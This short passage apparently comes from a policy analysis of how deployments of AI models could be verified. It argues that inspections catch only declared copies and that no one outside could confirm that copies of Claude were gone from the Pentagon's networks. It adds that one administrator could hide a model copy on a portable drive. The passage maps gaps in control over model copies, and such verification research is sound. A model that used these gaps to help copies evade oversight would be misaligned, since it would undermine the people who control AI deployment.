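These checks cover only copies that the ministry declares or the agency finds. Outsiders likewise could not check for undeclared copies after Claude was removed from the Pentagon's networks. The agency would have to depend on someone inside the ministry to report a copy missing from the list. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and interviews among their six layers of verification, but they doubt that these would work for small deployments, which need so few people. One administrator could keep a copy of this model on a portable drive without anyone else needing to know.
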